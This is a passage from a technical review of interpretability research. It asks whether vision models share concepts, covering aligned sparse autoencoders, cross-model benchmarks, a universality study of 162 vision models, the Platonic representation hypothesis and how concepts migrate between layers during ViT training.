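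An overcomplete dictionary has more concept vectors than dimensions, so some different codes must decode to the same vector. Sparsity could restore the equivalence if no two codes that the encoders actually produce decoded to the same vector. The duplicate stripe vector violates even this weaker condition, since "2.0 at 12" and "2.0 at 47" are both sparse and decode identically.

The step from consistency to translation requires exactly equal codes and perfect reconstruction, but not injectivity. Real SAEs achieve neither exact equality nor perfect reconstruction, and a small consistency loss doesn't guarantee that the codes are nearly equal. If both encoders shrink their codes by a factor of 100 and the concept vectors in both dictionaries grow by the same factor, reconstruction stays the same but the consistency loss falls by a factor of 10,000, regardless of which concepts are active.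 Fixing the length of the concept vectors prevents this.

### Measuring the two properties separately

Real representations don't come with a list of true concepts, so InterVenchA, a benchmark by Dhimoila and colleagues, measures whether something learned with one model's concepts still works with the other's. They applied it to base-size ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP models, using one vector per ImageNet image. Their results therefore describe whole images, whereas the original USAE results describe patches.

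The main tool is a sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use only a few concepts. Suppose a zebra probe trained on DINOv2 gives concept 12 a weight of 3 and concept 80 a weight of 1. To test translation, the benchmark combines SigLIP's concept vectors with the same weights, 3 times vector 12 plus vector 80, and uses the result as a classifier on SigLIP's representations. To test consistency, it applies the weights to SigLIP's codes, 3 times the activation of concept 12 plus the activation of concept 80. The translation test depends on SigLIP's dictionary, and the consistency test depends on its encoder. In the stripes example, concept 12 would pass the translation test and fail the consistency test.

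Two other measures exist in both versions. "Unlearning" switches off the concepts that predict facial attributes in CelebA and checks whether ImageNet accuracy is preserved. "Targeted probe perturbation" does the same for ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes and checks accuracy on the other classes. In each case, the benchmark selects concepts in one model and switches off the concepts with the same numbers in the other. The consistency score averages these three measures. The translation score averages their translation versions, the R² of the translated representations, and faithfulness, which measures how well a model performs when translated representations replace its own.

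The table shows what each addition to ordinary reconstruction training achieved.

| Added to reconstruction | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Translation in distribution | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Consistency in distribution | 0.140 | 0.000 |
| Both in distribution | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| Translation and consistency | 0.733 | 0.619 |
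| All four, 10% of images paired | 0.729 | 0.813 |
| All four, 1% paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| All four, 0.1% paired | 0.602 | 0.544 |

Training for translation alone gave good translation but poor consistency. The codes themselves were fine within a single model, where the three consistency measures averaged 0.90, but they weren't interchangeable between models. Training for consistency alone gave no real translation. It scored 0.140, while two SAEs with no connection score 0.137. Both scores come entirely from faithfulness, since every other component is 0.

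The consistency figure of 0.602 is less reliable. In the same run, probes trained on one model's codes had an accuracy of 0 on that model but 0.46 on the others. A probe is unlikely to do better on other models' codes than on those it was trained for, so one of these accuracies may be wrong or come from a different set-up. The finding that translation failed doesn't depend on these accuracies.

Matching distributions alone gave no consistency in any of the three vision runs. The 0.524 for translation in distribution is hard to interpret, because the R² for individual images was 0 and the score fell back to 0.143 when the other distribution loss was added. Between the language models Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, however, consistency in distribution alone produced a consistency score of 0.294.

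Round trips were equally poor evidence. A round trip encodes a representation with A, decodes it into B, encodes the result with B and decodes it back into A. If concept 12 means stripes in A and wheels in B, stripes become wheels and then stripes again, so the round trip succeeds although the translation is wrong. An SAE trained on round trips scored 0.072 for translation and 0 for consistency. In the other runs, the round-trip R² was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, even without alignment, and lowest (0.121) in the run trained for translation.

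### CoSAE, universal SAEs and crosscoders

Dhimoila and colleagues call their combined method the Coupled SAE, or CoSAE. It uses an existing architecture, with a separate encoder and dictionary for each model. The training loss is the sum of the reconstruction loss and all four alignment losses. The two losses for individual inputs use only the paired images.

The good result with 1% of the images paired matters most where pairs are scarce. For two vision transformers, it is more surprising that consistency was lower with every image paired (0.619 against 0.795), since additional correct pairs shouldn't make concepts correspond less well. This comparison doesn't show that fewer pairs are better, because the fully paired run also lacked the distribution losses. The consistency loss may also have had too much weight, since the codes in that run worked less well within each model, averaging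 0.71 on the three measures against 0.90 for CoSAE.

Here is how CoSAE with 1% pairs compares with the two earlier methods:

| Method | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, summed code | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| USAE | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| CoSAE | 0.732 | 0.795 |

CoSAE ties with each of the other methods on that method's best score, and is the only one that does well on both scores. The USAE, which is trained for translation, is only moderately consistent. This agrees with the co-firing of about 30% that its developers measured on patches. Its consistency is still twice that of the translation-only run above, so how much agreement arises as a by-product depends on details of training.

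The crosscoder's summed code is the same for both models, so a pure measure of consistency would give it a score of 1. Its score of 0.794 shows that the benchmark also measures how useful the codes are for classification, and that CoSAE's score of 0.795 may be close to the practical maximum. The crosscoder's agreement comes from summing the encoders' outputs and disappears when each encoder is used alone.

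Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) found independent evidence of this problem in language models. In *SharedSAE*, they trained shared dictionaries on four models with about a billion parameters each and compared their method with SPARC, an earlier method in which all the models select the active concepts together. SPARC's activations correlated better between models than SharedSAE's when the models selected concepts together, but worse when each model selected its own. SPARC's reconstruction of Gemma 3 also fell from 63% of the variance to 25% when each model selected its own. SharedSAE lets a single random model select the concepts in half of its training steps, and its encoders still agreed when they were separated. Each selected 128 concepts per token, and on average about 59 of these were selected by all four.

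Any claim of agreement based on a shared dictionary should therefore come from encoders that each see only their own model.

### Do people see the same matches?

Dhimoila and colleagues tested their benchmark against human judgement. Participants saw a reference set of the ImageNet images that most strongly activate a concept in one model, then chose the more similar of two sets from another model. One set belonged to the concept with the same number, and the other to a concept picked at random. Eight colleagues and relatives, who were told nothing about the purpose beyond a short task description, completed 2,063 trials.

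All the concepts came from successful probes, with an accuracy above 0.9 in their own model. There were three conditions:

| Condition | Selection | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Control | SAEs trained without alignment | 51.7% |
| Aligned, bad | CoSAE, probe accuracy below 0.2 in the other model | 58.6% |
| Aligned, good | CoSAE, probe accuracy above 0.9 in the other model | 66.5% |

The odds of a correct choice were 1.50 times as high for matches the benchmark rated good as for those it rated bad (95% interval 1.24 to 1.81), and 2.75 times as high as for the control (95% interval 2.27 to 3.34). These estimates come from a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between concepts.

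This is evidence that the probes detect something people can see, but 66.5% is modest when guessing gives 50%. Participants would score about the same if they recognised a third of the good matches and guessed on the rest. The task was also fairly easy, because the wrong answer was a random concept, which seldom resembles the reference. The rate would probably be lower if the wrong answer were a closely related concept.

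The badly matched concepts also did better than the control, so the benchmark probably misses some partial correspondence. The study tested only one of its measures, transferred probe accuracy, and only at the extremes. Results varied much more between concepts than between participants, so a repeat of the study would gain more from adding concepts than from adding people.

### How much the benchmark can establish

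The same team designed the benchmark and the method that does best on it. CoSAE trains directly for both properties that the benchmark measures, while the USAE trains for only one, so its lower consistency is unsurprising. This doesn't make the distinction between the properties wrong, but others need to confirm the ranking of the methods. One outside result suggests that the ranking may change. Zhu and Luo trained a USAE on the same three kinds of model and obtained an R² of 0.61 when rebuilding a model from its own code, but only 0.20 from another model's code. They were also comparing the USAE with their own method.

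The measures also depend on human labels, mainly the ImageNet classes. A blur concept and DINOv2's concepts for converging lines affect the scores only as far as they help predict a class or a facial attribute. Two dictionaries that match perfectly on dog breeds but poorly on scene geometry could still score well. Dhimoila and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are proxies and that nothing checks the concepts themselves against a known truth.

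Their framework doesn't explicitly represent concepts specific to one model either. A concept active only in DINOv2 increases the consistency loss, so training can lower that loss by weakening the concept or by creating an imitation of it for SigLIP. If CoSAE finds no such concept, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Zhu and Luo's method has separate dictionaries for private concepts, but they report that the division into shared and private depends on a training setting that they know no principled way to choose.

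### A test with known private factors

To find out whether alignment training destroys private concepts, Dhimoila and colleagues built artificial data with a known answer. Two artificial models each produce 64-dimensional vectors from 32 factors, four of which are active at a time. The models share all 32 factors, eight of them or none. A factor counts as recovered if the activity of one concept correlates with it at 0.8 or more, and as matched if the same numbered concept recovers it in both models. With eight shared and 24 private factors per model, the averages over five seeds were:

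| Training | R² | Private factors recovered | Shared factors matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.994 | 100% | 2.5% |
| With consistency | 0.994 | 100% | 10% |
| With translation | 0.847 | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| With both distribution losses | 0.954 | 100% | 5% |
| With all four | 0.809 | 98.8% | 97.5% |

Training for translation matched nearly all the shared factors and kept nearly all the private ones, but made reconstruction somewhat worse. When the models shared nothing, a permutation test classed no concepts as shared after either translation training or the full combination. Alignment training therefore doesn't have to erase private concepts or create false shared ones.

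Translation training alone was enough here, unlike in the vision experiment, probably because the dictionaries were small. They had between 32 and 64 concept vectors in 64 dimensions, so they could be injective, and the theory predicts that translation then brings consistency. In another synthetic test, with 3,072 concept vectors in 384 dimensions, translation training scored 0.99 for translation and 0.00 for consistency. The data also differed in other ways, but the contrast fits the theory. The small dictionaries also make the result about private concepts less reassuring, because they had room for every shared and private factor, whereas private concepts in a real SAE have to compete for space.

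### Six checks for a claimed match or difference

The checks below start with the explanations that take the least work to rule out. They apply both to concepts matched across separate dictionaries and to entries in a shared dictionary.

1. Repeat the extraction with a second seed. If the concept or its match disappears, the claim rests on one training run. The information may still be there. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that SAE concepts which don't reappear have little individual effect on reconstruction and prediction, but belong to low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear. The next step is then to compare the subspaces instead of single concepts.

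2. Run the whole comparison on two dictionaries from the same model. Every "model-specific" concept in this control is a false alarm. If the control produces about as many as the comparison between models, the method explains the differences and they reveal nothing about the models. The low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found between seeds suggests that the false-alarm rate can be very high.

3. Compare the match with a permutation baseline. If it is no better than matches between shuffled inputs, there is no evidence of correspondence. Passing is necessary but proves little. In the synthetic test with all factors shared and no alignment training, about 26 of 32 same-numbered concepts passed a strict permutation test without representing the same factor. The probable reason is that exactly four factors are active at a time, so any two different factors have a correlation of about −0.02,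 which 20,000 test inputs are enough to detect. The size of the correlation matters as well as its significance.

4. Test on new images, preferably from another dataset. If a match fails there, it probably depended on things that occur together in the original images, such as hands and squat racks. If a supposedly model-specific concept becomes active in the other model, the original images were too narrow to reveal it. Ognev and colleagues moved their language-model dictionary to Wikipedia, which it had never seen, and agreement between the models hardly changed.

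5. Intervene, either on the image or on the concept. If removing the stripes from a photograph lowers the activation in only one model, the two concepts respond to different things that usually coincide. If both activations fall but switching off the concept affects only one model's output, the models share the concept without using it in the same way. Partial agreement is common. Ognev and colleagues scored how their shared concepts relate to the models' inputs and outputs, and these scores correlated between models at only about 0.5. In the synthetic test, a change along a shared factor in one model translated into a change whose cosine similarity with the correct direction was only about 0.4, although nearly all the shared factors were matched.

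6. Ask people to match the images without telling them which sets belong together. If they do no better than chance, the top images don't show a common visual feature, and any name for the concept is unsupported, even if the numerical match is real. The wrong answers should include closely related concepts, and some trials should contain no true match, to show how often people find similarities that aren't there. Automated judges are cheaper but need checking themselves. Liao and colleagues found that vision-language models asked to summarise a concept directly often produced poor descriptions.

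## What universal concepts reveal about vision transformers

Even a match that passes all these checks has several possible explanations. Two models may both have a concept for stripes because stripes are common in photographs, because both models learned from ImageNet, because both are transformers, or because their training tasks reward it. Comparing two or three models can't separate these explanations, since the models usually differ in several ways. Separating them requires a large collection in which some models differ in only one respect.

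The search for shared concepts began with single units. The best-known example is *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid and colleagues, 2023). According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), it showed that vision models with different architectures, tasks and training data share units that correspond to similar visual concepts. But searching unit by unit can miss concepts spread over many units.

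### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

The broadest evidence comes from *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which compared 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, nine MLP-Mixers (which mix information between patches without attention) and three hybrids. Every model processed the same 22,248 photographs from THINGS, a database of everyday objects, with 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. The comparison used each model's penultimate layer.

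For each model, they computed a table S of how similar every image is to every other, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then approximated it as

S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has one row per image, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, which plays the part of a concept, and its entries (loadings) give the strength of that dimension in each image. Suppose a zebra photograph loads 0.8 on an animal dimension and 0.5 on a stripes dimension, and a striped shirt loads 0 and 0.9. Their predicted similarity is 0.8 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

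Loadings refer to images rather than to a model's columns, so dimensions from any two models can be compared directly. Mahner and colleagues measured the agreement between two dimensions as the squared cosine similarity of their loadings. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the 50 dimensions of one model with the 50 of another, and corrected each result for chance by shuffling the images. A dimension's universality is its average corrected agreement with its partners in the 161 other models.

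The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores between 0.0003 and 0.54. Two factorisations of the same model from different random starting points agreed at a median of 0.84, a practical maximum for the score. The most universal dimensions reached 64% of it. 80% of models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter. Untrained networks scored close to the minimum, so architecture alone doesn't produce universal dimensions.

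Because the score is an average, it doesn't show which models share a dimension. A dimension that matched perfectly in the other 50 transformers and in no other models would score 50/161, or 0.31, and so would one that matched moderately well everywhere. So a concept found only in vision transformers could look only moderately universal. Recomputing the scores among the 51 transformers would reveal such a concept.

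The score also falls when models divide the same concept more or less finely. If one model has a dimension for dogs and another divides the same images equally between large and small dogs, the squared cosine similarity with either half is 0.5. If the second model divides them equally into four groups, the similarity with each group is 0.25. Some dimensions that look model-specific may therefore represent concepts that other models divide differently.

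### What the universal dimensions contain

Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 images with the largest loadings on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and asked whether the images shared an object or meaning, a visual appearance, both, or neither. The images showed no clear pattern for 78% of the least universal dimensions, but for only 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, the images shared an object or meaning, with or without a common appearance. The share of dimensions whose images had only a common appearance, such as a colour or texture, was about the same at every level of universality.

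A second measure, which did not depend on human judgement, was the share of a dimension's variance that lies between the 1,854 kinds of object. A dimension that loads equally on all 12 zebra photographs and on nothing else would have a share of 100%. A dimension for red objects that loads equally on three of the 12 photographs of every kind would have a share of 0%. The share averaged about 78% for the most universal tenth of dimensions and 29% for the least universal tenth, and its correlation with universality was 0.63.

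The choice of images favours this result. THINGS shows single, centred objects selected by category, so object categories account for much of the variation that any model can encode. A concept for converging lines, like the one Thasarathan and colleagues found only in DINOv2, has little chance of appearing. Mahner and colleagues repeated the scoring on ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles, and the models kept roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.81). But that doesn't show that the same kinds of dimension are universal on both sets of images.

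Fifty dimensions also describe the 22,248 images only coarsely. They can capture broad concepts such as animals or food, but not the thousands of narrower ones in an SAE. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether models share fine distinctions, such as between calm and breaching whales.

### Shared, influential or recognisable

Three claims about a concept are easy to confuse: that several models have it, that it affects their outputs, and that people would recognise it. Vielhaben and colleagues matched a blur concept between DINO and MAE. The concept is shared and recognisable, but the match doesn't show that blur affects either model's outputs.

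The human descriptions above concern the first and third claims. The two are strongly related, but one can be true without the other, since people could see a pattern in 22% of the least universal dimensions.

To measure each dimension's influence, Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time and checked how much worse the others explained the model's similarity table. This loss was almost unrelated to universality, with a correlation of 0.01 across all dimensions and a median of 0.08 within models. Dimensions peculiar to one model therefore shape its similarities as much as universal ones do. Firing frequency inflates the strong correlation between co-firing and importance in universal SAEs, so that correlation conflicts with this result less than it seems to.

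Neither measure of importance takes the model's outputs into account. A dimension can account for much of the similarity between images and still have no effect on a classifier that doesn't use it. Testing whether a dimension affects the outputs would mean removing it from the network, as RSVC's replacement test does with a concept. Mahner and colleagues' dimensions consist of loadings on images, so a researcher would first have to find a corresponding direction in the model's representation.

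### Which differences between models matter

To find out what makes a model's dimensions universal, Mahner and colleagues averaged each model's 50 scores and compared groups of models that differ mainly in one respect. In the table, ω² estimates the share of the variation between models that the grouping explains, and g is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. The p-values are corrected for the number of tests, except in the last row.

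| What differs | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers | ω² = 0.07, p = 0.33 |
| Task, with the same network and images | 23 ResNet-50s | ω² = 0.60, p < 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised training | 10 ResNet-50s | contrastive higher, g = 1.76, p = 0.065 |
| Images only, captions, or both | 9 vision transformers | captions alone lowest, ω² = 0.38, p = 0.43 |
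| ImageNet with 1,000 or about 21,000 classes | 12 matched models | g = −0.18, p > 0.99 |
| Source of image-text pairs | 7 CLIP ViT-Ls | less varied than random sets of seven models, p = 0.009 |

Universality was not clearly related to model size or accuracy either. Its correlation with the number of parameters was 0.08, and its rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy was −0.04 among the 101 models with a reported accuracy.

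Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. Their evidence is good for model size and the number of ImageNet classes, and reasonable for architecture, although the 95% interval for the architecture effect extends to 0.29. The evidence is weaker for the training objective, where the estimated effects are large (a difference of 1.76 standard deviations and an ω² of 0.38). Neither is statistically significant, but with ten and nine models, respectively, only very large effects could be.

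The task comparison supports the opposite conclusion. All 23 networks come from Taskonomy, a project that trained one architecture on the same images for many tasks, so differences in universality must come from the task. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on three-dimensional structure, other geometric tasks and two-dimensional tasks. Among individual tasks, object classification scored highest and removing noise from images scored lowest.

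Training data can also matter if it is narrow enough. In a separate comparison of four models that differ only in their data, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored between 0.102 and 0.106. The seven CLIP models were trained on different datasets, but all of these were large, varied collections from the web. Their similar scores show that one such collection works about as well as another, but not what would happen with very different images.

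### Monkeys and people

Mahner and colleagues also tested whether the universal dimensions resemble biological vision. They used each model's dimensions to predict the activity of neurons in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. Models with higher universality predicted this activity better, with a correlation of 0.74.

The human judgements came from a task in which people see three objects and choose the odd one out. A model's prediction depends on how similar its loadings are for the three images. Models' accuracy on this task correlated with their universality at 0.76.

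These correlations across models may partly reflect a group of specialised models that do badly on everything. The Taskonomy groups had average universality scores between 0.05 and 0.12, against a median of 0.22 for all models, and there is little reason to expect a network trained to remove noise to group objects as people do. A comparison within each model avoids this problem. Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions at the median score and found that the more universal half better predicted both neural responses and human judgements. On the odd-one-out task, the more universal half was right 42% of the time and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The advantage is consistent but small, and both halves get most choices wrong.

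Universality rose in eight of nine models that had received further training to match human similarity judgements. This evidence is closer to an experiment than the correlations are, because it compares each model before and after the further training. It shows that fitting human judgements can make a model more typical, but doesn't show that models become typical for the same reason as people.

### Why models might agree

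Shared architecture is the weakest of the four explanations, because the same dimensions recur in networks with and without attention and are absent before training. Transformers may still share additional concepts with each other, but a score averaged over mostly convolutional networks would tend to hide them.

Mahner and colleagues suggest that universal dimensions reflect the visual world itself, which would also explain the resemblance to brains. In photographs, many properties of an object occur together. Animals tend to have eyes and fur and to stand on grass, so a model that groups animals together can predict many things at once. Almost any varied set of photographs contains these regularities, and many training tasks reward a model for using them.

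However, the models learn from images that people have selected, not from a random sample of the visual world. People photograph things that interest them, and ImageNet's creators then chose images to fit named categories. A self-supervised model trained on ImageNet never uses the labels, but this selection still shapes its training data. With existing models, it is therefore hard to tell whether shared concepts come from common image statistics or from similar training data. Training on video from a camera that nobody aims, with no selection by category, would help separate these explanations.

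The models are also a selected group. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours systems for tasks people find useful. Together with the Taskonomy results, this suggests that much of the agreement comes from the combination of varied photographs of objects and a task that rewards telling objects apart. How much each contributes is unknown.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

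A more ambitious explanation is the Platonic representation hypothesis, on which Dhimoila and colleagues base their expectation of shared concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as models grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's idea that what we perceive is a shadow of an ideal reality. Their most striking evidence is that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same items as close together, even though one kind takes only images as input and the other only text.

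The main measurement used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, a vision model found the ten nearest other images, and a language model found the ten captions nearest to that image's caption. The score, called mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, is the share of the ten neighbours that appear on both lists, averaged over all images. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

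*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the usual similarity measures rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Width is one cause. For two unrelated representations of width d whose columns are independent and have equal variance, the paper's formula implies a linear CKA of roughly d/(n + d) on n images. At a width of 768, this baseline is about 0.43 for 1,024 images and 0.015 for 50,000. Columns in real models are correlated, which lowers the baseline, but it still grows with width. Depth is another cause. Researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely.

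Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the images and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best pair of layers. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language model quality from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which points are near each other but not on the overall arrangement. Even among close neighbours, the models matched on which points were close but not on the distances. A correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero, so the global trend is weaker than it had seemed but hasn't necessarily disappeared.

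Koepke and colleagues doubt the local agreement as well. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because the collection has nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest. The overlap stayed stable when they instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection at each size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is agreement about broad categories.

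This criticism applies mainly to comparisons between images and text. Pairs of models that process the same kind of data, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image network, kept a nearest-neighbour overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections. On ImageNet, the pairwise distances in DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a rank correlation of about 0.82. Vision models therefore seem to share much more fine structure with each other than with language models, though at an overlap of 0.5, half of the nearest neighbours still differ.

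Koepke and colleagues also found that the result depends on how agreement is measured. Vision and language models agreed 83–92% as much as vision models agreed with each other when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as much when measured by the rank correlation of all distances. Three directions accounted for 80% of the CKA comparison. A few strong directions can hide disagreement in the others, as in the example where one feature with a large variance raised CKA to 0.99.

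*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the dispute by arranging criteria for alignment in a lattice, from weaker to stronger. The Platonic hypothesis is that models agree by the strongest criterion, but its main evidence is neighbour overlap, which is among the weakest. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much agreement counts as "convergence".

### Neighbours are not concepts

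None of these measurements concerns individual concepts. Suppose two models both encode a car's make and pose, but the first gives make three times the weight of pose and the second does the reverse. For any photo A, suppose photo B shows the same make in a different pose and photo C shows a different make in the same pose. If each difference has size 1 before weighting, the first model places B at distance 1 from A and C at distance 3, while the second places B at distance 3 and C at distance 1. A's nearest neighbour is therefore B in the first model and C in the second, even though both models encode both concepts and a linear regression could predict either representation perfectly from the other.

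Rotating a representation doesn't change its distances or neighbours, but SAEs trained on the original and rotated versions can still learn different concepts, as can SAEs trained with different seeds. Neighbour overlap, whether high or low, therefore doesn't establish whether two models have the same list of concepts.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects that some of the apparent alignment may come from random or spurious correlations rather than a shared representation of reality. Shuffling the images, as Gröger and colleagues do, removes agreement that arises by chance, but not agreement between different things that occur together in the data, like the hands and squat racks in the barbell photographs.

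### Concepts that change layers during training

A concept may also seem missing because the researcher looked in the wrong layer. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed concepts through the training of a small supervised model, a ViT-Tiny with 12 layers and tokens of width 192. They trained it on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data) and saved copies along the way. They then trained a separate SAE with 960 concepts on the CLS tokens from each layer of each saved copy.

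To follow a concept, they compared its activations on 50,000 images with those at other layers and epochs. For each comparison, they applied the original SAE to the other layer or epoch, also found the most similar concept in the SAE trained on it, and kept the higher of the two rank correlations. A concept's position is a weighted average of the layers where it has a strong match. If it matches equally well at layers 6, 7 and 8 early in training and at layers 4, 5 and 6 later, its position moves from 7 to 5. A move of more than one layer counts as migration, unless the concept is spread widely over the network.

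Most migration happened early in training and went towards earlier layers. Where migration was strongest, concepts moved about 2.5 layers on average. Migration towards deeper layers was rare and never involved more than about 4% of the concepts at any starting point. Concepts in deep layers settled sooner and more firmly than those in shallow layers. Shallow concepts often lasted a long time but were less likely to keep their position.

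The share of class-specific concepts also grew during training. Of the 825 active concepts that Järve and colleagues tracked from epoch 1, 70 responded mainly to one ImageNet class. Of the 1,406 tracked from epoch 300, 461 did, or about a third. Training a model for longer may therefore give it more class-specific concepts, even with the same architecture and data.

Two finished models may therefore be at different stages of processing at the same layer number. If stripes are clearest at layer 5 in one model and at layer 7 in the other, a comparison at layer 5 can make the concept look model-specific. Kondapaneni and colleagues found a larger shift of this kind between DINO and MAE. The penultimate layer, which Mahner and colleagues used, is a safer choice because deep concepts are the most stable. Mahner and colleagues also repeated their human descriptions at three earlier depths, and the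 more universal dimensions were again more recognisable. Deeper layers had more object-related content.

Searching all layers for a match avoids missing a concept that appears at a different layer, but it also makes chance matches more likely. The permutation baseline therefore has to cover all the layers too, with the images shuffled the same way in every layer, as Gröger and colleagues recommend for similarity scores.

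Järve and colleagues' own matches have the same problem, because each is the best of 960 candidates or the result of the original SAE, whichever is higher. Their threshold for a strong match is also relative to each concept's other matches, so a concept with only weak matches still gets a position. They report results only for the CLS tokens of one small model trained with labels. Finding out whether patch concepts migrate in the same way, or whether the same concept settles in different layers in DINO and MAE, would require repeating the analysis during self-supervised training.
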